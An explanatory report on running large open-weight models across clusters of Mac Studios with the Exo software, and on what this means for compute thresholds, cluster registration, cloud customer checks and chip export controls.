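# Exo-style distributed inference, compute governance and the spread of open-weight models

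## How a few consumer computers can run a very large open model

Exo is free, open-source software that joins several personal computers to run an AI model too large for any one of them. It comes from EXO Labs, a London company founded in 2024 by Alex Cheema, now its chief executive, and Mohamed Baioumy, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer. Exo matters for compute governance, the attempt to steer AI development and use through control or knowledge of computing hardware. Governments can restrict exports of advanced chips, attach legal duties to models that took very large amounts of computation to train, or require cloud companies to identify their customers. Such measures work best on hardware that is scarce, concentrated in a few places or recorded somewhere. Desktop computers bought from a shop fit that description less well, and how far a stack of them escapes these measures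 depends first on what it can do.

Exo works only with open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers produced by training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model and run it. Exo can't run closed models because their weights stay on their developers' servers. Running a trained model to get output is called inference, and it takes far less computation than training. In a 2026 talk to engineers, *Frontier AI at Home (literally)*, Cheema described the company's mission as driving down the cost of running frontier systems locally. He thinks people should own the AI they depend on rather than rent it.

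EXO Labs drew notice in 2024 by linking Mac minis, Apple's smallest desktops. The company says its current software runs on Mac Studios, Mac minis and MacBook Pros with Apple's own chips. Linux users can build it from source, but in August 2026 it still ran there only on the main processor, not on the graphics processor (GPU), which does the heavy arithmetic on a Mac. Machines running Exo discover each other automatically, and the program divides the model among them based on their memory and the speed of the links between them. Once the owner has downloaded the weights, the cluster can run without an internet connection.

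### Why memory comes first

A language model generates text one token (often part of a word) at a time. For each token, the GPU performs multiplications using the model's weights, so the weights need to be in fast memory. If they do not fit, the computer must repeatedly read them from disk, which is too slow for ordinary use.

Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta released on 15 October 2026, has 816 billion parameters. At the 16 bits per parameter in which Meta trained it, the weights alone take up more than 1.6 terabytes. Quantization shrinks the model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which reduces quality somewhat. At a nominal 4 bits, the model takes about 493 GB, according to Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026). This is more than the 408 GB that exactly 4 bits per parameter would require, because the format also stores scaling factors beside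 the weights and some parts of the model presumably keep a higher precision. The largest Mac Studio has 512 GB of memory, which leaves 19 GB for the operating system and the intermediate results of inference. Apple concludes that the model cannot fit on a single machine.

Macs suit this work because their GPUs can use nearly all of the computer's memory. The DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop AI computer, can do arithmetic much faster than a 2025 Mac Studio but has a quarter of the memory.

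### Prefill and decode

Inference has two phases, which strain different parts of a computer. During prefill, the model processes the user's whole prompt at once and builds a KV cache, which stores vectors for each token at each layer so that they don't have to be recomputed later. Every token in the prompt has to attend to the others, so the arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt's length, while the amount of data to move grows only in proportion to it. For long prompts, computing speed therefore determines how long the user waits for the first word.

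In the next stage, decode, the model produces its answer token by token. For each token, the GPU must read the weights and the cache from memory but does little arithmetic on each number, so speed is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the GPU. A cloud provider eases this limit by processing many customers' requests together, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. Someone running a model at home for one person doesn't have other users' requests to combine in this way.

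EXO Labs exploited the difference in October 2025. In *NVIDIA DGX Spark™ + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*, its engineers ran prefill on the Nvidia machine and decode on a Mac Studio, sending the cache across layer by layer while prefill was still under way. With an 8-billion-parameter model and a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the Mac alone took 6.42 seconds, the DGX Spark alone took 4.34, and the pair took 2.32. The pair was 2.8 times as fast as the Mac (the "4x" in the title roughly matches the gain in prefill alone). The test provides little evidence about very large models, since this one fits easily on either computer.

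### Two ways to split a model

A model consists of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. The simplest way to split a model between two computers, called pipeline parallelism, is to put the first half of the layers on one and the second half on the other. For each token, the first computer runs its layers and sends the result to the second, which runs the rest. This doubles the available memory, but it does not speed up decode for a single user because each computer waits while the other works.

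Tensor parallelism instead gives each computer a slice of every layer, and all the computers work on the same layer at the same time. Each reads only its slice of the layer, so a token can come out sooner. But the computers must combine their partial results before the next layer can begin, typically twice per layer. These messages are small, so the delay before each one arrives matters more than the network's bandwidth.

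Apple recently made that delay tolerable by adding support for remote direct memory access (RDMA) over Thunderbolt 5 cables in macOS 26.2. RDMA moves data from one Mac's memory to another's, bypassing the processor and networking software that usually handle the transfer. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, tested it on four Macs lent by Apple and found that the delay fell from 300 microseconds to under 50. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports that Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters, went from 5 tokens a second over a standard connection to 25 with RDMA.

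### Muse Spark Open on four Macs

Muse Spark Open uses only a small part of its weights for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights and each token passes through only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token, called active parameters, number 42 billion and take up about 25 GB at the same storage per parameter as the whole model.

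Memory bandwidth gives a quick estimate of the maximum speed. The M5 Ultra chip in the newest Mac Studio can read 1.2 terabytes a second from memory, so reading the 25 GB needed for each token takes about 21 milliseconds, which limits output to about 47 tokens a second. A pipeline has the same limit however many machines it contains, because the machines take turns. With tensor parallelism over four machines, each reads a quarter of the 25 GB at the same time as the others, so the reading takes a little over 5 milliseconds and the limit rises to almost 190 tokens a second.

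Apple measured just over 36 tokens per second on four Mac Studios with a context of 8,192 tokens. Each token therefore took about 27 milliseconds, of which reading the model's weights from memory at the ideal speed would take 5.

Communication accounts for part of the rest. A model with 60 layers (a round number for illustration) would need about 120 exchanges per token, which would add 6 milliseconds at 50 microseconds each. The GPU also runs each layer as a series of small programs, called kernels, and launching each one takes a fixed amount of time, however small the slice of the model. Cheema said that Qwen 3.5, another open model, ran on a Mac about 50 per cent slower than theory allowed, and that merging unnecessary kernels raised its speed by 30 per cent. Reading the KV cache also takes time. Slicing an expert block into quarters probably leaves pieces too small to use the full memory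 bandwidth.

Tests of Exo itself allow a rough check on this. Apple used MLX, its open-source framework for running models on its chips. Exo uses MLX for computation on each Mac and communication between them, so Apple's result indicates what the layer beneath Exo can do but does not measure Exo. EXO Labs quotes speedups of up to 1.8 times on two devices and 3.2 times on four when its software uses tensor parallelism. The benchmarks it displays are Geerling's, from December 2025, on the older M3 Ultra. Qwen3, with 235 billion parameters, reached 32 tokens a second on four machines. Kimi K2 Thinking reached 21.6 on two machines and 28.3 on four, as AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* reports.

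Doubling the number of machines therefore made Kimi only 1.3 times as fast, well short of the company's best case. Time per token fell from 46 milliseconds to 35. If one part of that time halves when the number of machines doubles and the other part stays fixed, the fixed part is about 24 milliseconds, and no number of additional Macs would push Kimi much past 40 tokens a second. This is a crude estimate from two data points, and better software can shrink the fixed part. Still, it fits the pattern in Apple's result that pooling machines makes room for a bigger model but soon stops adding much speed.

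Thirty-six tokens a second is faster than most people read. A cluster running nonstop at that rate, producing one answer at a time, would generate about three million tokens a day. That is plenty for one person or a few software agents, but far less than a commercial service generates. Reliability was also limited in 2025: Geerling, using prerelease software, found that the cluster performed very well when it worked but sometimes needed a complete restart.

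### What the hardware costs

Geerling's four machines, with 1.5 terabytes of memory between them, cost just under $40,000. Cheema gave the same figure in the spring of 2026 for running GLM 5.1, which Cheema described as a trillion-parameter open model. Cheema expected about 20 tokens a second, compared with the 50 or so that cloud users are used to. The estimate was based on Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory, which Apple had just stopped selling during a worldwide memory shortage.

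Apple brought back the 512 GB Mac Studio in October 2026. It now starts at $22,299, up from $9,499 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. A 256 GB machine costs $10,799. Muse Spark Open can run on either two 512 GB machines or four 256 GB machines, according to Meta's setup guide.

| Cluster | Total memory | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Geerling's mixed M3 Ultra cluster, December 2025 | 1.5 TB | just under $40,000 |
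| Four 256 GB M5 Ultra machines, November 2026 | 1 TB | $43,196 |
| Two 512 GB M5 Ultra machines, November 2026 | 1 TB | $44,598 |
| Four 512 GB M5 Ultra machines, November 2026 | 2 TB | $89,196 |

This is consumer hardware in the sense that anyone can order it from Apple's website, but it isn't what households typically buy. The owners are more likely to be small companies, laboratories and well-paid enthusiasts.

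In the same talk, Cheema forecast that $5,000 would buy "close to frontier level performance running quite fast" within 18 months, or by about autumn 2027. The forecast depends on a hundredfold improvement in performance per dollar, which Cheema thinks is possible if gains in models, kernels, hardware and the surrounding software multiply one another. So far, hardware has become more expensive. Upgrading from 96 GB to 512 GB of memory cost under $10 per gigabyte in 2025 and now costs over $37, and $5,000 no longer covers even the entry-level M5 Ultra Mac Studio, which costs $5,499.

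The forecast could still prove right if small models improve. Apple's tests included Qwen 3.8, a 27-billion-parameter model that needed at most 68 GB and ran on one Mac. If models of that size come to match today's very large models, the cost of capable local AI will fall steeply without anyone having to pool machines.

### Local clusters, volunteer networks and distributed training

Writers on "decentralised AI" often confuse three activities that have little in common technically. Exo does one of these, linking machines that one owner keeps in one place. The fast connection requires a cable between every pair of Macs. Geerling found no Thunderbolt 5 switches to avoid this, so the clusters in these tests stopped at four machines and six cables.

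Petals, an earlier open-source project, shares inference among strangers over the internet. Dria's *Introducing dnet* credits both Petals and Exo as inspirations for Dria's own software. Each Petals volunteer hosts some of a model's layers, and a user's request travels from one volunteer to the next. A message between distant homes takes tens of milliseconds, around a thousand times as long as one between Geerling's Macs, which is too slow for the constant exchanges that tensor parallelism requires. Users also have to trust the strangers who process their data. Because anyone can join the network, investigators can too, whereas they can't simply join a private cluster on someone's desk.

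Distributed training, which splits the work of training a model across many machines or sites, is much more demanding than distributed inference. A common training recipe keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every parameter, to store the weight itself, its latest correction and a running record of earlier ones. For a model of Muse Spark Open's size, that is some 13 terabytes, more than 25 times what the 4-bit version needs to run. Training also has to process an enormous body of text, so its speed is limited mainly by arithmetic, which data-centre chips do much faster than Macs. Exo does not do distributed training, although EXO Labs maintains a separate toolkit, EXO Gym, for distributed AI research. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with a modest amount of new data, is more demanding than running a model but less demanding than training one from scratch, and Apple presents it to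 developers as another use for a cluster of Macs.

### Four properties that make compute governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, is the standard statement of the case for governing AI through hardware. It compares computing power with the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, and identifies four properties that make computing power easier to govern.

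Compute is detectable because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings with conspicuous demands for power and cooling. By contrast, a Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra peaks at about 300 watts, so four of them draw roughly as much as a toaster. Compute is excludable because a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold or a cloud company can switch off, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm or a downloaded file of weights. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips, look up their speed and estimate how many operations a training run needed, which lets a law set a threshold. Its supply is concentrated because a handful of firms design the leading AI chips and depend on very few manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan. Those manufacturers rely on one Dutch company, ASML, for the most advanced lithography machines. TSMC also makes Apple's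 chips, but these go into computers that millions of people buy for ordinary work, and a control at that point would affect all of them.

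## Training thresholds and the tracking of large clusters

Laws and policy proposals measure computing power in two ways. For a training-compute threshold, the developer adds up the arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model, and legal duties begin once the total passes a set number. A cluster threshold applies to hardware and depends on how many operations per second a group of linked chips can perform, whatever the owner uses them for. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens the first quantity to the distance a car has travelled; the second is closer to the car's top speed.

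### The training thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, so its provider must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The total includes compute used for the main training run, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

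The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later the EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

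California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 with a threshold ten times as high, at 10^26 FLOP. Developers above it must meet transparency rules and report incidents, and they may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. Penalties run up to $1 million, according to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

Both laws came after US Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, which set the first such threshold to take effect. The order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

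### What a year of home use adds up to

A developer's duties under these laws arise from training, before anyone outside the company can download the weights. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models kept inside a company may still fall under the EU Act. Running a downloaded model at home neither triggers nor cancels the developer's duties, because the amount of computation used in training is the same wherever the model later runs.

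Home use would fall far below the thresholds even if inference counted. A model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, per active parameter to generate a token. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters, so it needs about 84 billion FLOP per token. At the 36 tokens a second that Apple measured on four Mac Studios, it would use 3 trillion FLOP a second, or about 10^20 FLOP in a year of nonstop output. That is a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold and a millionth of California's. Processing prompts also takes computation, and software agents often process many more input tokens than they generate. But even a cluster that processed a hundred input tokens for every token it generated would reach only a thousandth of the EU threshold in a year.

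Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, because the computer must also work out how to correct each weight. Training runs cover trillions of tokens, and a model with as many active parameters as Muse Spark Open would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 40 trillion. At the speed Apple measured, four Mac Studios would take about 35,000 years to generate that many tokens.

Fine-tuning is the only form of training a home user might do. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have treated a model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP as a separate model with duties of its own. No desktop cluster could do that much. Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chips that researchers use as a yardstick, would take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP of training, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*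 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, four H100s would take 240 years to reach SB 1047's figure, and four Macs would take longer because they are much slower at arithmetic.

Fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour with little computation. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single GPU. No threshold in force or under discussion would cover a job that small.

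### Is training compute a good proxy for risk?

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises two of the main critiques of training-compute thresholds. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Much of what a model can do depends on how people use it after training. Pistillo and Villalobos list four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of computation for inference.

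The last method needs no extra training. The developer lets the model reason at greater length, or has it attempt a problem many times and keeps the best answer. Ansari gives a hypothetical example of a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model had to answer in one pass, but only 10^24 if it could use more compute during inference. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would fall below both the EU and the California thresholds.

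This method is slow on a home cluster. A thousand attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, add up to ten million tokens, which would take more than three days to generate at 36 tokens a second. Running several attempts at once would shorten the wait, but a data centre can run all of them together.

Better training methods probably matter more to home users. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research finding that improved algorithms do as much for language models as doubling training compute every nine months. Over three years that is a factor of 16, so a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 6 × 10^23 in 2026. Small models benefit too. A model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the Qwen model that Apple ran on a single Mac, would have to train on about 62 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold. A developer could train a capable model of that size on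 far fewer tokens, and the EU's presumption would not apply to it.

The threshold is also becoming less selective among the largest models. In April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Erben and colleagues propose raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. This would let regulators concentrate on fewer models, but would also exempt the developers of more open-weight models from the extra duties.

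Defenders reply that a threshold is only a first step. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* calls it "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Developers can estimate training compute before they begin, and regulators can check it afterwards, but nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies. Models that exceed it then undergo evaluations, which assess risk more directly. Ansari accepts thresholds as a useful pre-screen that is insufficient on its own. Pistillo has also defended them as practical in other work, so the two camps disagree less than it first appears.

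This reply is persuasive about large new models, provided that regulators update the threshold and use their power to designate dangerous models below it. It doesn't help with a small model that passes unnoticed, or with anything people do to a model after its release. Both gaps exist for anyone with the weights and enough memory to run them, so pooling consumer machines doesn't create either one.

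### Where regulators would draw the line for clusters

Executive Order 14110 also set a hardware threshold. It covered clusters in a single data centre that had fast links between their chips and could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a company would have needed about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold.

Some newer proposals set much lower thresholds. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, which would require governments to register and monitor every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this treaty with two other proposals, one by Aguirre and one by Miotti and colleagues, which would license clusters above somewhat higher computing speeds.

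| Threshold or cluster | Operations per second | Number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^20 | about 100,000 |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10^18 | about 1,000 |
| Proposal by Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 | about 100 |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 |
| Four Mac Studios, if each were as fast as an H100 | 4 × 10^15 | 4 |

The last row deliberately overstates what the Macs can do, yet four machines would still reach only a quarter of the strictest limit and one 25,000th of the old American one. To reach the strictest limit, each Mac would have to match four H100s. In a data centre, four H100s and their supporting equipment draw about 4 kilowatts, while a Mac peaks at about 300 watts.

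### Power use and detection

Registration works only if the authorities can find clusters that owners fail to declare. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how small a site can be before finding it becomes impractical. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts, and its only misses were four facilities of between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

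A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive exterior features, and its 100-kilowatt power demand is normal for a mid-sized business. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single piece of open research. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

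Four Mac Studios draw at most 1.2 kilowatts, about an eightieth of what the container uses. Scher and colleagues count sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents among the largest AI data centres. At a kilowatt per chip, such a site draws over 100 megawatts, more than 80,000 times as much as the Macs. Running at their peak all year, the Macs would use about 10,500 kilowatt-hours, roughly as much as an average American home. An electricity company could notice the increase, but an electric car or a heat pump can add a similar amount. Even at much larger sites, power use is only a coarse signal. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that it cannot be used by itself to distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

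Sales records are a more promising way to find small clusters. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, although it has located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the total. Apple could presumably list the people who ordered a Mac with 512 GB of memory. Neither study proposes this. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer GPUs, and under the draft treaty governments would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales only of chips above one H100-equivalent.

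### Counting memory as well as speed

Rahman finds that a determined developer could train a model above any existing or proposed threshold by spreading the work over many clusters, each too small to register, though at considerable extra cost. Limits based on speed alone make this easier because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, and a cluster of them can hold a much larger model than an equally fast cluster of H100s. Limits could also measure a cluster's memory.

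Rahman therefore proposes that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This memory consists of stacked chips placed right beside the processor, where they can deliver data very quickly. By Rahman's estimate, the rule would raise the cost of secretly training a 10^25 FLOP model by about half. It would place little burden on others, because ordinary research workstations and single eight-GPU servers have less memory than this, and computers that render film graphics generally use another type.

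Macs have an unusual amount of memory for their speed. A 512 GB Mac Studio has more than six times the memory of an H100, and four together have 2,048 GB, well above Rahman's limit. But Apple uses low-power memory of a kind also found in phones and laptops, so a rule that counts only high-bandwidth memory would not apply to Macs.

The current draft treaty also contains a 1,280 GB limit, but it refers to "accelerator memory" without naming a type. Its definition of AI chips includes GPUs and may extend to other hardware that people can repurpose for AI. Since a Mac's GPU can use nearly all of its memory, four linked 512 GB Macs would probably exceed the limit. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to a later annex, which could include or exclude Macs.

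Registration under the treaty would be a heavy burden for such an owner. Clusters above the limit would have to be in declared facilities, open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect that some small groups of chips would have to move into larger data centres, where their owners would use them remotely. They don't consider this onerous, because cloud customers already work that way. But it would defeat the purpose for people who bought the machines to keep their AI at home.

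Scher and colleagues chose their limit partly to spare hobbyists, reasoning that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and that very few individuals own that many. Exceeding the memory limit costs much less, since three 512 GB Mac Studios have 1,536 GB in total and cost $66,897. Read literally, the draft could cover even more people, because its limit applies to the combined chips in one building. An office with 41 laptops would exceed the limit if each had 32 GB of memory that its GPU could use.

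The same rule would miss some of the clusters that matter most here. Muse Spark Open runs on two 512 GB Macs or four 256 GB ones, only 1,024 GB in either case. To include them, a regulator would have to lower the limit, which would bring in more offices, laboratories and design studios.

It is also unclear what the authorities would gain from registration. The limit exists to prevent secret training, for which Macs are poorly suited. Even if they ran as fast as H100s, four Macs would need eight years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the treaty would ban training runs. Registration would mostly identify people who run existing models, which the treaty doesn't try to stop. Scher and colleagues concede that once developers have released a model's weights, preventing people from using it is "not feasible". They would instead ban fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP for models that predate the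 agreement.

Sastry and colleagues advise governments to exclude consumer-scale computing from these controls, mainly to protect privacy and avoid giving the authorities too much power over ordinary computing. They estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so narrow rules would leave nearly everyone unaffected. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, likewise expect that small amounts of unregistered computing power would remain available under a strict international system. They think governments could still control the most powerful models, which they consider the main source of international security risks.

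For now, the case for an exemption is strong because a memory rule wide enough to include home clusters would burden many people and do little to prevent large-scale training. But Sastry and colleagues warn that consumer computing and dangerous AI work may become harder to separate. They expect hardware and software progress to put more risky capabilities within reach of computers that governments cannot practically control. They propose using the more powerful systems that governments can still oversee to develop defences before that happens.

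## Customer checks at cloud providers and export controls on chips

Registration puts duties on whoever owns a cluster. Customer checks and export controls instead work through a supplier, either a cloud company that rents out computing time or a firm that exports chips. Both depend on the customer needing something the supplier can refuse. Someone who already owns four Mac Studios and has downloaded an open model's weights no longer needs either supplier to run it.

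### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) duty for companies that rent out large amounts of AI computing power. It would be like that of banks, which must verify who their customers are and report suspicious activity to the government. US export controls at the time stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but not from renting them, and American cloud companies did not have to find out who was renting.

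The checks would apply to customers whose total computation reached a set threshold. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting it at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. Only a handful of models would have reached it, and their developers could afford the paperwork (one estimate put the cost of training GPT-4 at $50 million). Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate a customer's total without looking at its code or data. Alerts at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold would give the companies time to act.

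A provider would then establish the customer's legal identity, directors and ultimate owners. It would ask what the computing was for, keep records, watch for changes in use and report "high-risk" customers to the government. Possible warning signs include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern and being on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. Officials could order the provider to cut off a customer who broke the rules.

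When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split theirs into smaller ones to avoid being reported. An AI developer could likewise evade checks by dividing a project among several accounts or cloud companies. Egan and Heim want providers to share information to catch this, though antitrust law may hinder such sharing.

The proposal covers the development of advanced models, not inference. It mainly targets developers who need thousands of connected GPUs. They cannot switch to desktop computers, so home clusters do not weaken the scheme for its intended purpose. Egan and Heim also accept that the proposal would miss some dangerous uses of smaller models, because a threshold low enough to catch them would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

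Egan and Heim prefer checks on cloud customers to controls on chip sales partly because a provider can switch off rented computing at any time, whereas exported "chips cannot be retracted nor their end use controlled". The same is true of a Mac once it has been sold. Egan and Heim suggest that the government might later extend the scheme to hardware sellers and to companies that use their own chips, but only where the computing power could exceed the threshold. That might bring in Meta's data centres. To cover Apple's sales of individual Macs, the government would have to lower the threshold so far that much of the computer trade would have to check its customers.

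### The rule proposed in 2024

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, proposed its own know-your-customer (KYC) rule in January 2024 in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would require American companies that rent out servers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have to report any foreign customer who used their servers to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

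The identity check was much broader than Egan and Heim's because it applied regardless of the amount of computation. A foreign customer who rented one server to run an open model would have to provide identification, unless the provider had obtained an exemption.

The rule has not taken effect. The public comment period closed in April 2024, and two years later Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the government as processing the responses. The duty to report AI training came from Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked, but the identity checks are based on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could presumably still finish that part.

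A rule requiring cloud providers to check customers' identities would give foreign users more reason to own their hardware. Even without the rule, cloud customers leave some trace. Companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security that they normally ask for an email address and a payment method. Investigators lose that lead when a person runs the model at home. It is uncertain how useful the lead is, since some commenters thought malicious users could evade identity checks.

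### Monitoring AI at the point of use

Identity checks are one of several ways to govern inference. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari classified 20 mechanisms for monitoring AI use, verifying claims about it or enforcing limits on it. Fifteen of these already have a technical basis in commercial production.

The fifteen controls are not necessarily all dependable, because a mechanism gets the top rating if a major provider uses the underlying technology, even if it is not yet reliable enough for regulators. A second rater scored seven of the 20 mechanisms and gave five the same rating, which is reasonable support from a small sample. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards inside a model, although controls on the platform that runs it may survive.

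The ratings rely on evidence from four commercial vendors. Ansari treats models on consumer hardware as a limit on the ratings' coverage and does not rate them separately. Ansari distinguishes four roles: the developer, the deployer who runs the model, the end user, and anyone who fine-tunes it or builds software around it. In a commercial service, the deployer can log a user's requests and refuse some of them. On a home cluster, the deployer and the user are the same person, who can also fine-tune the model and turn off any filter.

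Apple sold the computers, EXO Labs published the software and a website supplied the weights. Each dealt with the cluster's owner before any use that might concern a regulator, and none needs to be in contact with the cluster while it runs. A regulator who wanted a shared point of monitoring would have to create one, for instance by requiring Apple to build monitoring into every Mac. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries raises sharper privacy problems than monitoring training runs, and those problems would be greater still on a personal computer.

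### The limits on chips and the consumer exception

Export controls apply earlier than customer checks, when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad. The performance limits took roughly their present form in October 2023, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at 16 bits.

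Chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more need a licence for export to China. A TPP of 4,800 equals 300 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Controls on data-centre chips can start at a TPP as low as 1,600 if the chip's performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough.

The controls are looser for consumer chips. They do not cover a chip with a total processing performance below 4,800 if it is not "designed or marketed for use in data centers". A faster consumer chip needs a licence unless the Bureau uses its discretion to allow an exception. The limits apply to individual chips, so linking four computers with Exo does not change the classification of the chips inside them.

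Apple's M5 Ultra probably falls outside the advanced-chip controls. EXO Labs rated the M3 Ultra, the chip's 2025 predecessor, at 26 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The M5 Ultra would have to be more than eleven times as fast to reach 300 trillion, and Apple sells it in a desktop computer. Wider embargoes still restrict shipments of ordinary computers to countries such as North Korea.

The regulations still distinguished data-centre chips from other chips in November 2026. Chip factories must presume that an advanced logic chip exceeds the limit and is meant for data centres unless they can show otherwise. A new rule gives them fewer ways to show this if the Bureau has not approved or authorised the chip's designer, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the changes, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is aimed at designers in certain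 countries who order advanced chips from factories elsewhere, rather than at established American companies such as Apple.

### When consumer chips fill a data centre

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examined whether China could exploit the exception on a large scale. It simulated a Chinese effort to stockpile gaming GPUs and use them in data centres, in three scenarios running to 2035. In the baseline scenario, the buyers imported GPUs legally while trying not to provoke tighter rules. In the second, which IAPS considered implausible and used as an upper bound, they spent heavily and kept broad access to the market. In the third, better enforcement restricted legal purchases and made the buyers rely partly on smuggling.

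A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of GPUs over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could reduce the total to about a third of that. High-end consumer GPUs cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offered three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. But IAPS estimated that data-centre GPUs would be about three times as fast as consumer GPUs at training large models in 2025, and five times as fast by 2035.

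The stockpile would have been enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly. Within five years it could have trained a model with as much compute as IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5, which would have been a significant capability but would not have kept up with the frontier. The stockpile would probably have provided no more than about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips, so IAPS thought the effort would make sense mainly if domestic production fell short of expectations.

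IAPS advised the Bureau to keep the data-centre distinction for now, because it knew of no technical definition precise enough to stop chip designers from adjusting their products to fall just outside it. It also recommended denying exceptions to organisations on the Entity List and to any future consumer GPU well suited to large AI workloads.

These were forecasts, and the models IAPS used for comparison are now old. The study is also of little use for assessing Macs, because it was about training. A Mac Studio has much more memory than a gaming GPU but is much slower at arithmetic, so a warehouse full of them would be poorly suited to training a large model.

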